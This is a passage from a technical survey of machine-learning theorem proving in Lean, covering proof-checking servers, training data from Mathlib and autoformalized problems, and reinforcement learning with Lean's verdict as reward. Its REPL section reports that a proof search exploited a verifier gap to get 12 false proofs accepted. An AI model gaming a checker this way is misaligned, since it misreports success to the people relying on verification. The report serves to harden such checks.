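| Kimina Lean Server, Mathlib preloaded, 8 processors | same | 0.75 s | 2.13 |
| Kimina Lean Server, 64 processors | 9,419 valid proofs | not given | about 20 |
| Milikic and colleagues' pool, 64 workers | 78,074 checks of outputs from three provers | not given | 0.835 |

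Preloading Mathlib cut the median time to a fifth or less but only doubled the number of checks per second, because a minority of slow proofs took up much of the time. Slow proofs may also explain most of the gap between the last two rows. When Milikic and colleagues ran both systems on the same 10,000 proofs, the average times were close, at 0.179 seconds for theirs and 0.164 for Kimina. Going from 32 to 64 workers made their system 15% faster, but going to 96 added less than 1%.

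Dos Santos and colleagues used 7.5 GB of memory per processor, and Xin and colleagues used about 8 GB. Srinivasan and Patawar ran LAMP on a single machine with 24 GB, which is enough for an agent that checks a few proofs at a time.

Slow tactics also make a time limit necessary. Limits range from 15 seconds per proof in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which counts anything longer as a failure, to 180 seconds in Milikic and colleagues' final tests. A proof that times out may still be valid. Milikic and colleagues reran 870 proofs that had exceeded a 60-second limit, this time allowing up to 600 seconds. Of the 797 that finished, 58.1% were valid.

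These errors matter most in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from them to avoid correct but slow proofs. After the same amount of training, a model trained with a 13-second limit proved 59.8% of test problems in one attempt, compared with 62.4% for a model trained with a 60-second limit. An overloaded machine can also cause time-outs. When Xin and colleagues doubled the number of simultaneous checks from 8 to 16, the median check time rose from 1.05 to 4.68 seconds and overall speed did not improve. The verdicts stayed the same under their 150-second limit, but a 15-second limit would leave much less room for such slowdowns.

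Milikic and colleagues also trained models that run on a graphics processor to predict the result of Lean's checks. The models were about four times as fast as the team's 64 Lean workers and were right 87.8% of the time. That may be good enough to replace slow checks during training, but Lean still has to do the final check. The most careful final checks are much slower. Comparator, Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs, took a median of 95.7 seconds in Xin and colleagues' tests.

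### Updates that break proofs

NuminaMath-LEAN, a large collection of competition problems, shows how quickly Lean code becomes outdated. Its problems were written for Lean 4.15, from January 2025. When Kripner and Straka loaded about 102,500 of its statements into Lean 4.27, 5,529 no longer worked. They tested only statements, and proofs can also break because of the premise names and tactics they use.

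The connecting software also goes out of date. By June 2026, Reservoir listed 55 versions of the REPL, with recent ones built for particular Lean releases. Hsiang and colleagues warn that new Lean versions are often incompatible with older code, and LeanDojo-v2's editor supports only the Lean version used by the latest LeanDojo-v2 release.

Staying on one Lean version keeps results comparable but prevents the model from using newer parts of Mathlib. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, for example, still used Lean 4.9 in 2026. AXLE instead offers several versions, and its repair tool removes settings that no longer exist. Agents handle renamed lemmas better because they can search for the new names, while a model that writes a proof in one go can use only the names it learned in training.

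### Proof states that mislead

The text of a proof state can leave out information that a model needs. The two copies of `3 / 2 / 3` in the earlier example look identical although their types differ. Lean also prints some variables with a dagger, as in `n†`, to show that tactics can't refer to them by name. Kripner and colleagues add a step that gives such variables usable names.

Splitting a human proof into states and tactics is even harder. A single line may apply one tactic to every goal, or try a tactic and continue if it fails, so the program has to work out which goals each tactic changed. Kripner and Straka rerun every extracted proof in Lean and discard those that fail, which removed 9.53% of Mathlib's tactic proofs.

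A more serious problem appeared in the REPL's own tactic mode. In April 2025 Kripner (2025) reported that it accepted this proof:

```lean
theorem self_application : 1 = 0 := by
  rw [self_application]
```

One false proof uses the theorem to prove itself. Morrison explained that the REPL never sent proofs built in tactic mode to the kernel. By then, this gap had let the search program that became NanoProof find 12 false proofs of competition problems. Kripner and Straka print one of these, which Lean rejects when given the whole file, with the error "don't know how to synthesize placeholder".

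A fix the next day made the REPL check the entire proof after every tactic, which stopped the false proofs but caused valid ones to fail. When a proof splits into two branches, the REPL doesn't carry work from one branch to the other, so the whole proof always appears unfinished. LeanTree checks only the part that each tactic adds. Kripner and Straka still export every finished proof and check it with ordinary Lean, which is sensible for any prover that builds proofs one tactic at a time.

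### What the strongest systems use

The strongest systems of 2026 are agents. In January, Liu (2026) announced in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* that an agent using Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 had solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a hard university competition. The agent had no training specific to Lean. Axiom Math's system, which runs on AXLE, also solved all 12.

One reason is that an agent can use the best general-purpose model available and switch when a better one appears, while a tree search like NanoProof's needs its own training data and software. An agent can also use Lean's errors, look up unfamiliar definitions and divide a long proof into lemmas. In the LAMP tests, three specialised provers (models trained mainly to write formal proofs) proved 1.1% to 8.9% of the theorems, even with the new definitions in their prompts.

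It is not always clear how much an agent does alone. Joseph Myers, a member of the Lean community, asked whether people had set Numina's budgets and methods after seeing how earlier attempts went. Liu replied that the team had calculated the budgets afterwards, and that the agent had split off part of one problem into a new file on its own.

Tree search has so far used less computation but proved fewer problems. NanoProof proved 50.8% of the MiniF2F competition problems within 16 attempts per problem, using less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's tree-search prover. Goedel-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs, reached 88.1% with 32 attempts. Kripner and Straka point out that nobody has compared small search-based provers with large language models using equal computation. The two approaches also combine well. BFS-Prover-V2, which searches one tactic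 at a time, proved 86.1% of the problems alone and 95.1% when a general-purpose model planned the proofs.

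## Getting training data from Mathlib and from outside it

General-purpose models learn some Lean from ordinary pretraining, but a specialised prover needs many Lean statements and proofs. Mathlib is the obvious place to start. Its source files lack much of the information needed for training, including the proof states between tactics, so researchers run Lean on the library and record what happens at each step.

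### What one theorem yields

Mathlib treats angles that differ by a full turn as equal, and the function `to_real` converts an angle to the real number between −π and π that represents it. One theorem states that the angle π/2 converts to the number π/2, and the proof mainly has to show that π/2 lies in the allowed range. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) shows what its toolkit extracted from the Lean 3 version of this theorem. The table adds the theorem's statement and an example of a plain-language description.

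| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Formal statement | `((π / 2 : ℝ) : angle).to_real = π / 2` |
| Proof state and next tactic | `⊢ -π < π / 2 ∧ π / 2 ≤ π`, then `split` |
| Proof state and next tactic | `⊢ -π < π / 2`, then `linarith [pi_pos]` |
| Premise | `pi_pos` is short for `real.pi_pos`, defined at line 122 of `trigonometric/basic.lean` |
| Plain-language description | "The angle π/2, written as a real number, is π/2." |

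The symbol `⊢` marks the goal. The tactic `split` breaks an "and" into two goals, and `linarith` proves the first from the fact that π is positive. The outer part of the Mathlib proof is a term, and only the inequality uses tactics. These two tactics are therefore only part of the proof, but they are still good examples for a model that proposes one tactic at a time.

Each kind of record suits a different training task. A model that writes whole proofs learns to predict the proof from the statement, while a model for tree search learns to predict the next tactic from the proof state. Premise records train a program to search the library. Descriptions paired with formal statements train a model for autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into formal code.

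Unlike the other records, the descriptions usually come from a language model that reads the code, and they can be wrong. For *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024), four Lean experts checked 60 such descriptions and judged 72% successful. The rate was 87.5% for a set of basic theorems and 57.5% for a random selection. Newer models probably do better, but the gap suggests errors are most common for advanced theorems.

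### How LeanDojo traces premises

Lean allows theorems in different parts of the library to share a short name, such as `pi_pos`, and the elaborator uses context to determine which one is meant. Yang and colleagues modified Lean to record where each name in a proof appears, the full name the elaborator resolves it to, and where Mathlib defines it. They used the modified version only to extract data, so their changes could not make Lean accept a false proof during testing.

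The toolkit extracted 96,962 theorems with their proofs from 3,280 files in Mathlib as it stood on May 11, 2023. The proofs contained 212,787 tactics, and 59% of these used at least one premise. The dataset also lists 128,163 definitions and theorems that a proof could use as premises.

A proof can only use premises that come earlier in the same file or from files it imports. LeanDojo identifies these premises for each theorem, which reduces the number of candidates to 33,134 on average. Yang and colleagues trained ReProver, a prover that searches these candidates before it writes a tactic. One model converts the proof state and each premise into vectors, and is trained so that a state's vector is close to those of the premises the human author used. ReProver passes the closest matches to a second model, which writes the tactic. The second model's input has room for only 10 to 15 premises.

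To test ReProver, Yang and colleagues divided the theorems in two ways, each time keeping 2,000 for the final test. The first division was random, which is common practice, but Mathlib often has several similar theorems in a row. For example, two neighbouring theorems about quaternions have the same one-line proof, `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]`. If one is in the training set, a model can prove the other by copying. In the second division, every test proof uses at least one premise that no training proof uses, so these two theorems could not be split between the training and test sets.

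| Prover | Theorems proved, random division | Theorems proved, unseen premises |
|---|---|---|
| ReProver | 51.4% | 26.2% |
| ReProver without premise search | 47.5% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4 | 28.8% | 7.5% |
| `tidy`, a Mathlib tactic without machine learning | 23.8% | 5.4% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that random divisions had led earlier papers to overestimate their provers. Copying can't explain the whole drop, though, because the tactic `tidy` learns nothing from the training set and its score still fell by more than three quarters, while ReProver's fell by about half. The second test must therefore also contain harder theorems, probably because it leaves out the easy ones that need no premise. Premise search helped by a similar amount in both tests, 3.9 and 3.3 points. It was less accurate in the second, where its first ten results included 28.5% of the premises used in the human proofs,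 down from 38.4%.

LeanDojo was the first open toolkit to provide all of this, and later datasets follow its approach. Yang and colleagues extracted 91,766 theorems from the Lean 4 version of Mathlib in June 2023, at first without premises. Kripner and Straka have since divided 92,927 proofs from a recent Mathlib into about 287,000 steps for their tree-search prover. They split compound tactics into simple ones and record how much of the proof remains after each step, which LeanDojo's data lacks.

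### Why Mathlib is not enough

The data extracted from Mathlib in 2023 amounts to about 0.14 billion tokens. *LEAN-GitHub* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used it to fine-tune a model that had already trained on 200 billion tokens of mathematical text, over a thousand times as much. Mathlib has grown since, but is still tiny by comparison.

Mathlib's theorems also differ from the competition problems that researchers usually test provers on. Mathlib develops theories, so a typical theorem is a general fact about quaternions or angles that later proofs can cite. A typical competition problem asks for something too specific to belong in a library, such as the digit n that makes 2007 + 10n divisible by 11. ReProver, which was trained only on Mathlib, proved 26.5% of the MiniF2F competition problems and 13.8% of those in ProofNet, a set of exercises from undergraduate textbooks.

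Finally, a library contains only finished proofs. Yang and colleagues note that it omits the failed attempts behind a proof, which can make the author's choice of tactics hard to learn from. A model can therefore learn little from Mathlib about recovering from an error.

### Lean code from GitHub

Wu and colleagues tried to collect all the Lean code written outside Mathlib. They found 237 Lean 4 repositories on GitHub with an estimated 48,091 theorems, then discarded 90 that used outdated versions of Lean 4. Only 61 of the remaining 147 compiled without changes. Lean's standard build tool fails on a whole project if one part fails, so the team compiled files separately, which also let them use files that did not belong to a properly set up project.

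Wu and colleagues collected 28,597 theorems proved with tactics and 218,866 tactics, slightly more tactics than LeanDojo had extracted from Mathlib. The subjects include logic, matroids and olympiad problems. There are no translation errors because people wrote the statements directly in Lean. However, the code has not been through Mathlib's review, and they give no error rate.

Outdated code should become less of a problem as more projects gain maintainers. The Lean Pool archive maintains the finished projects it accepts, whether people or AI wrote them, and Tau Ceti is a similar effort for AI-written mathematics.

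### Problems translated into Lean

Far more mathematics exists in ordinary language than in Lean, so most of the growth in data has come from autoformalization. The usual product is a formal statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. For example, Su, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*, use a problem that asks for the sum of k²/2ᵏ over all positive integers k. The formal version has to be a claim that someone can prove:

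```lean
theorem lean_workbook :
  ∑' k : ℕ, (k^2 : ℝ) / 2^k = 6 := by sorry
```

The problem doesn't give the answer 6, so a model would have to solve it before translating it. Su and colleagues avoid this by adding the known answer to the text of such problems.

This statement comes from Lean Workbook, one of the first large translated datasets. To make it, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Lean Workbook*, repeatedly generated translations, filtered them and improved their translation model. They took the problems from Art of Problem Solving, a forum about competition mathematics. *FMC* (2025) uses a similar procedure on other competition problems:

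1. A language model translates the problem into a Lean statement.
2. Lean checks whether the statement compiles.
3. A model translates the statement back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original problem.
4. If either check fails, the model tries again with the error in its prompt.

Published sizes for Lean Workbook vary with the version and the filter. Wu and colleagues list 57,000 theorems, and *FormaRL* (2025) reports 25,200 pairs of problems and translations after filtering. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 140,000 statements.

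Later datasets are much larger. According to *Beyond the Library* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-Prover translated high-school and undergraduate problems into 8 million formal statements and proofs. Wu and colleagues list only 870,000 theorems for the same dataset, so the larger number probably doesn't count distinct problems. They also list the dataset as closed, which makes its error rate hard for outsiders to measure. Goedel-Pset, which was used to train Goedel-Prover, has 1.64 million statements and is public.

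Other teams have put more work into filtering and variety. *CriticLean* (2025) trains a model to judge whether a translation keeps the meaning of the original. Its dataset, FineLeanCorpus, has 285,957 problems from many sources and covers a wider range of difficulty than Lean Workbook. *MathForm* (2026) introduces FormalVerse, a dataset of about 367,000 examples. MathForm's software looks up relevant mathematics and revises translations that fail a check, so it can translate statements that a model gets wrong on the first try. Training on the results teaches a model to translate such statements in one attempt.

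*From Solvers to Research* describes Herald as working in the other direction, starting from Mathlib's code and adding descriptions in ordinary language. Herald has about 580,000 pairs, more than Mathlib has theorems, because its developers also reworded descriptions and derived new examples from the steps of existing proofs. The formal side starts from statements people wrote, so the main risk is an inaccurate description. The expert check of 60 descriptions above shows how common such errors can be, although it did not cover Herald.

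Su and colleagues tested 500 examples from each of four datasets with Lean 4.27, a version from 2026.

| Dataset | Entries available | Share of sample that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| Leanabell, a combined collection | 1,130,000 | 93.0% |
| Lean Workbook | 13,500 | 92.0% |
| NuminaMath | 104,000 | 90.6% |
| Herald | 580,000 | 86.6% |

A statement can compile and still be a misformalization, meaning that it differs in meaning from the original problem. The failure rates of 7% to 13% are therefore a lower bound on the share of bad examples. They also include both statements that never compiled and statements that Lean updates broke. The NuminaMath result also depends on the test, since only about 5% of its statements failed in Kripner and Straka's test with the same Lean version.

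The collections also contain material from one another, so adding up their published sizes would count many problems more than once. Su and colleagues found that 15% to 20% of Leanabell duplicates material from NuminaMath and Lean Workbook.

### Proofs written by models

A translated problem needs a proof before a model can learn to prove things from it. Developers usually have an existing prover attempt each statement and keep the proofs that Lean accepts. Zhang and colleagues started with 1.52 million statements, including 400,000 conjectures that an earlier prover had generated. They obtained 220,000 examples, each with an accepted proof and an explanation in ordinary language. Of the problems from NuminaMath, 19% yielded such examples, compared with 7% of those from Art of Problem Solving.

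This filter removes invalid proofs, but it also removes most of the hard problems because the prover can't solve them. Two recent projects try to use these failures. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted the Lean errors from failed problems into seven categories, such as unknown names and type mismatches. They then had a language model write easier versions of each problem that avoid the step that failed. This raised the success rate of autoformalization by 30% in relative terms. Their dataset has about 800,000 examples, each with a proof that Lean accepted and a translation that passed a check like the third step above.

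*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) broke hard problems into parts instead. A model turned informal solutions to Goedel-Pset problems into Lean outlines, usually with 2 to 10 steps and `sorry` for the details. Each step became a separate theorem, giving 518,000 in total. Removing those that Lean's automation proved immediately left 307,000, of which Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 145,000.

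Checking proofs in Lean also limits how fast a dataset can grow. Leang and colleagues expanded theirs to about 2 million examples by rewriting each statement in five ways, such as making the theorem simpler or more general. Their own prover wrote one proof for each new statement, and they kept every proof that referred to the right statement, without checking it in Lean. When they later checked a random 2,000 of these proofs, Lean accepted 87.8%, so about one in eight of the new examples trains the model on an invalid proof. They accept this because research on programming had found that unchecked examples could still help.

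In *OProver*, David Ma, Kaijing Ma and colleagues (2026) built OProofs, the largest of the 2026 datasets covered here. It contains 1.77 million different statements and 6.86 million proofs that Lean accepted. They combined NuminaMath, Lean Workbook, Goedel-Pset and other public sets, then removed exact and near duplicates. They also searched web pages and GitHub for mathematical statements and translated them into Lean with CriticLean's model. Provers then attempted every statement, with access to Lean's error messages and to proofs of similar theorems.

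OProofs also includes some of the failed attempts that Mathlib lacks. It has 280,000 examples in which a model receives a failed proof and Lean's errors and must write a better version. An earlier dataset of this kind, APRIL, had 22,000, according to *Beyond the Library*. OProofs has 51.8 billion tokens, over 350 times as many as the 2023 data from Mathlib, although the OProofs total includes prompts and the models' written reasoning.

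The new data still covers mathematics unevenly. A language model classified 59.5% of the statements in OProofs as algebra and only 4.8% as graduate level. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar bias in four earlier training sets. The mix of subjects in those sets matched MiniF2F well but not ProofNet, which covers more university mathematics. A prover trained on such data may improve on competition problems without getting much better at the kind of mathematics in Mathlib.

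### Experiments on the mix

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of each source by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on four combinations of sources. Their synthetic data consisted of Lean Workbook and automatically generated equations and inequalities. The scores are for one attempt per problem.

| Training data | Tokens (billions) | MiniF2F test | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 0.131 | 37.3% | 15.1% |
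| Mathlib and GitHub | 0.269 | 41.0% | 16.2% |
| Mathlib and synthetic | 1.286 | 46.7% | 17.0% |
| All three | 1.424 | 48.8% | 18.1% |

Synthetic data helped most on competition problems, where it added 9.4 points to the score from Mathlib alone. There was eight times as much synthetic data as GitHub data, so comparing the two doesn't show that synthetic data is better per token. On ProofNet it added only 1.9 points, which fits the difference in subject matter.

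The evidence for GitHub data is weaker. Removing it from the full mix lowered the MiniF2F score by 2.1 points, or about five problems. On a second set of 244 MiniF2F problems, adding it to the Mathlib data did not change the score. Kripner and Straka also saw no improvement when they trained a much smaller model on 64 million tokens of Lean code from the same repositories, but they used the code as plain text, without the proof states that Wu and colleagues had extracted.

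The models and datasets in these experiments were small by current standards. Ma and colleagues tested removing error messages or similar proofs from the prompt, but their main results don't show the effect of removing any one source from OProofs. So it is unclear how much human-written Lean still adds when a model is also trained on millions of machine-written proofs.

The quality of the proofs matters as well as their number. Provers trained only to write proofs that Lean accepts often write very long ones. One proof of a 2025 olympiad problem runs to 4,357 lines, 16 times as long as the informal proof by character count. Gu and colleagues trained a model to shorten proofs, using Lean to check that they remained valid. A prover trained on the shortened proofs did 2% better on MiniF2F than one trained on the originals. Gu and colleagues call this result preliminary, but it suggests that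 some of the value of human-written proofs may lie in their style.

Su and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked better on problems the model had not seen in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a model on 20,000 translated problems, then used reinforcement learning on about 16,000 others, scoring each translation on how well it kept the meaning. On Chinese college entrance problems, another language model judged 41.0% of translations faithful after fine-tuning alone, 51.4% after reinforcement learning on new problems, and 40.6% after reinforcement learning on problems already used in fine-tuning. A team with few problems may therefore do better to save some for reinforcement learning than to use all of them in both stages.

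## Training a prover with Lean's verdict as the reward

A model trained only on existing proofs learns to imitate them. To improve it further, researchers have it attempt theorems with no known Lean proof, check every attempt in Lean, and use the verdicts to adjust the model. Nobody has to read the proofs, so a training run can include millions of attempts. The two main methods are expert iteration, which discards rejected proofs, and policy-gradient training, which makes the model less likely to write similar ones.

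### Expert iteration

Expert iteration is fine-tuning in rounds. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its prover:

1. The current model writes proofs for theorems that earlier rounds left unproved.
2. Lean checks each proof.
3. The accepted proofs join the fine-tuning data.
4. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data produces the model for the next round.

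Each accepted proof is one the model could already find at least occasionally. After training on it, the model succeeds more often on similar theorems and may prove slightly harder ones. The first round needs a model that can already prove some theorems. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) made theirs by fine-tuning the general-purpose Qwen3 models on proofs generated by DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

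A theorem adds nothing to the training data if Lean rejects every proof the model attempts. The thousands of rejected proofs also go unused, although they contain information about what doesn't work.

### Rewards compared within a group

Policy-gradient training uses both accepted and rejected proofs. The usual algorithm for provers is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each theorem, the model writes a group of proofs, and each proof gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. GRPO then computes each proof's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the proof's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of proofs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage.

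Suppose Lean accepts 2 of 8 proofs. The mean reward is 0.25. The accepted proofs are 0.75 above it and the rejected ones 0.25 below, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. An accepted proof therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and a rejected one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Other results give these values:

| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
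|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success counts for more than a common one, and a rare failure counts for more than a common one.

Every token in a proof gets the same advantage, including the correct lines of a rejected proof, but much of the resulting error cancels out. Suppose eight proofs that the sum of two even numbers is even are identical except for one line, which is the correct `exists w1 + w2` in two proofs and the incorrect `exists w1 * w2` in the other six. On the shared lines, the two positive advantages add up to 3.46 and the six negative ones to −3.46, so training leaves those lines roughly as they were. The advantages don't cancel on the line that differs, so the correct version gains probability at the expense of the wrong one, without anyone having to label that line. Real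 proofs of the same theorem differ in many places, so it takes many groups for such effects to average out.

GRPO also limits the size of each update. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, the training objective gives no further benefit once a token's probability has moved 20% in the intended direction. For a token in an accepted proof that starts with a probability of 0.10, the incentive to raise it stops at 0.12. Lin and colleagues and Gu and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example become 0.75 and −0.25.

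The first row of the table shows the main weakness. If Lean rejects the whole group, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. This is common with hard theorems. If a model can prove a theorem once in 100 attempts, a group of 32 proofs has a 72% chance of containing no success. At one in 10,000, the chance is 99.7%. Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but they require more computation. Ren and colleagues already sampled 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems at every step, or 8,192 proofs. A server that checks 20 proofs per second would take about seven minutes to check them.

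Early gains from reinforcement learning were small. Zhang and colleagues note that it had improved DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 2024 model, by only 1.8%. Teams building later systems put much more work into finding problems that their models could learn from.

### Choosing problems, and disproving some

The simplest way to avoid groups without a success is to leave out the theorems that produce them. Ren and colleagues trained on theorems that were hard but solvable for the fine-tuned model. Lin and colleagues used only theorems with a success rate above zero and at most 75%. This saves computation but restricts training to theorems the model can already prove sometimes.

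Many statements given to a prover have no proof because they are false. When people checked a sample of the unsolved problems in Goedel-Pset, a large public dataset of translated problems, they found that over 80% were misformalized. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's tree-search prover, can learn from false statements because half of its training attempts try to prove a statement and the other half try to prove its negation (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A bad translation can therefore still lead to a useful proof, as long as Lean accepts the statement as well formed.

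AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from Mathlib. For reinforcement learning, a version of Google's Gemini translated about a million problems into 80 million formal statements, usually producing several for each problem.

A program called the matchmaker decides which statement to try next. A statement with few attempts or mixed results has a weight of 1. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, the weight falls to 0.1 if the statement remains unsolved after 8 attempts, to 0.001 after 12 successful proofs in a row, and to zero after a disproof. Each recent failure also raises the next attempt's search limit by 17%, up to a maximum.

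AlphaProof gives a reward of −1 for every tactic, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into two, one needing 2 more tactics and the other 5, only the longer branch counts, so the total from that point is −5 rather than −7. This encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. The network learns to estimate the total reward from any proof state, and these estimates guide the search. Failed attempts don't change the network. Its tactic-writing part trains only on successful proofs and disproofs, plus a 10% share of Mathlib data, so it learns much as it would in expert iteration.

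Training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's chip for neural networks), equivalent to 4,000 chips for 20 days. Translation took about another 100,000 TPU-days. Training reduced the amount of search AlphaProof needed per problem. The final network solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with 300 steps of search. Earlier versions could not match that rate even with far more steps.

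### Subgoals, variants and invented conjectures

A theorem that is too hard can still lead to easier ones. Ren and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, reason about each problem in ordinary language and then write an outline in Lean. For the theorem that ab ≤ 1 if a² + b² = 2, the outline could look like this:

```lean
theorem prod_le_one (a b : ℝ) (h : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
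  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - b)^2 := by sorry
  have h2 : 2 * (a * b) ≤ a^2 + b^2 := by sorry
  linarith
```

Each `sorry` becomes a separate theorem. The one for `h2` can use `h1` as a hypothesis:

```lean
theorem step2 (a b : ℝ) (h : a^2 + b^2 = 2)
    (h1 : 0 ≤ (a - b)^2) : 2 * (a * b) ≤ a^2 + b^2 := by sorry
```

These smaller theorems become training problems, both with and without the earlier steps as hypotheses. A prover with 7 billion parameters also attempts them, and if it proves every step, software joins the pieces into a proof of the original theorem. Ren and colleagues collected hundreds of such proofs for theorems that the small prover could not prove directly. They put DeepSeek-V3's reasoning before each proof and used the results to fine-tune a model with 671 billion parameters.

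Ren and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning with GRPO. At first, the model's proofs often departed from the plan in its own reasoning, so they penalized it early in training for leaving out planned steps. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can write proofs with or without reasoning first, and comparing the two modes gives some idea of what the reasoning adds. On the MiniF2F competition problems, the large model proved 82.4% within 32 attempts with reasoning and 73.8% without. Outputs with reasoning are about nine times as long, so comparing equal numbers of attempts is unfair to the mode without reasoning. But even with 1,024 attempts, which produce about 3.6 times as much text as 32 attempts with reasoning, that mode reached only 76.7%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the subgoals from that of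 reinforcement learning, because the reasoning mode had both.

Kimina-Prover, with about 70 billion parameters, also reasons before it writes a proof, but its developers made the training examples in the opposite direction. According to Ren and colleagues, the developers started with finished formal proofs and their informal counterparts, then had general-purpose models reconstruct the reasoning connecting the two. The first version proved 68.9% of the MiniF2F problems within 32 attempts, and a later one proved 84.0%.

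Lin and colleagues generated easier problems from failures in two ways. The first uses `extract_goal`, a Lean tactic that turns an unfinished goal into a separate theorem. In the failed proof with `exists w1 * w2`, the remaining goal is 2w₁ + 2w₂ = 2(w₁w₂), which is false when w₁ and w₂ are both 1. Because extracted goals can be false, they also added the negation of each one to the training problems. In the second, a model with 32 billion parameters writes, in ordinary language, simpler versions of unsolved problems and also harder versions of solved ones. Another model translates them into Lean, and a filter removes those that look trivial or wrong.

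The resulting provers have 8 and 32 billion parameters. The smaller one proved 84.6% of the MiniF2F problems within 32 attempts, more than DeepSeek's model, which is over 80 times as large. Training took more computation than this comparison suggests, because much of the early data came from DeepSeek's large model. Generating the examples of corrected proofs alone used 144 Nvidia H100 processors.

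Self-play Theorem Prover, which Dong and Ma introduced in 2025, generates its own problems by making conjectures that are close to existing theorems and within its ability to prove. From the inequality above, a model could conjecture that (a + b)² ≤ 4 under the same hypothesis. Such conjectures are more likely than the original problem to produce an accepted proof, so less of the training computation is wasted. The prover has 7 billion parameters and proved 65.0% of the MiniF2F problems within 3,200 attempts. The first Goedel-Prover, which is the same size and relied on translated problems, proved 62.7%. The 400,000 conjectures that Zhang and colleagues added to their training set came from Self-play Theorem Prover.

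### Feedback from failed proofs

Lean's error messages, as well as its verdict, can help a model learn. In the reinforcement learning for Goedel-Prover-V2, the model writes a new proof for half of the inputs and, for the other half, corrects a failed proof using Lean's errors. The reward still depends only on whether Lean accepts the result.

With two rounds of repair, the larger model's score on MiniF2F rose from 88.1% to 90.4% within 32 attempts. On PutnamBench, a harder set of university competition problems, it solved 57 problems instead of 43. Repair added at most a third more text to each attempt, while doubling the number of attempts without repair raised the MiniF2F score only to 89.8%, so repair was the better use of computation. Up to five rounds of repair, with room for much longer inputs, gave an average of 92.7%, slightly more than the 92.2% the model reached in 8,192 attempts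 without repair. The score fell significantly when Lin and colleagues removed the error messages but kept the extra rounds, so the model does use the content of the messages.

Other researchers make the reward more detailed. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research*, *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* uses Lean to find the valid tactics in a failed proof and the first tactic that fails. Two rejected proofs can then get different rewards, so a group of attempts with no successful proof can still be useful for training. But a valid tactic can still be a mistake. Lean accepts the wrong line `exists w1 * w2` and reports an error only three lines later, so a reward for valid tactics would treat the wrong line as correct and a harmless line as the error.

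ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 extends reinforcement learning to an agent's use of tools. According to the survey, the training covers calls to Lean and other tools as well as the text of a finished proof. This suits the strongest current systems, in which an agent also has to decide when to search the library and when to test a partial proof.

These systems differ in so many ways that their scores don't show which training method is best. *From Solvers to Research* recommends that researchers report the reward, the form of interaction with Lean and the amount of computation used before they credit a gain to reinforcement learning.

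### More reliable, but less varied

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat proofs that already worked. This raises the success rate of a single attempt, but the attempts also become more alike, so further attempts add less. Gu and colleagues measured this effect when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten Lean proofs. The reward was the share of the proof that the model removed, or zero if the new proof was invalid or longer. The table gives the average share removed with one attempt per proof and with the best of 32.

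| Training | MiniF2F, 1 attempt | MiniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds of expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning on the test proofs | 72.5% | 73.4% | 23.8% | 24.2% |

Reinforcement learning was clearly better than expert iteration with a single attempt, but with 32 attempts expert iteration was slightly better on MiniF2F and clearly better on PutnamBench.

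Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern in the later stages of training, when the success rate for one attempt rose while the rate for 32 attempts fell. They countered this by averaging the parameters of the trained model with those of the model before training, once after fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning. For example, if training changed a parameter from 2.0 to 3.0, an average with equal weights sets it to 2.5. Giving more weight to the old model lowered the success rate for one attempt, but up to a point it raised the rate for 32.

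### Training on the test problem itself

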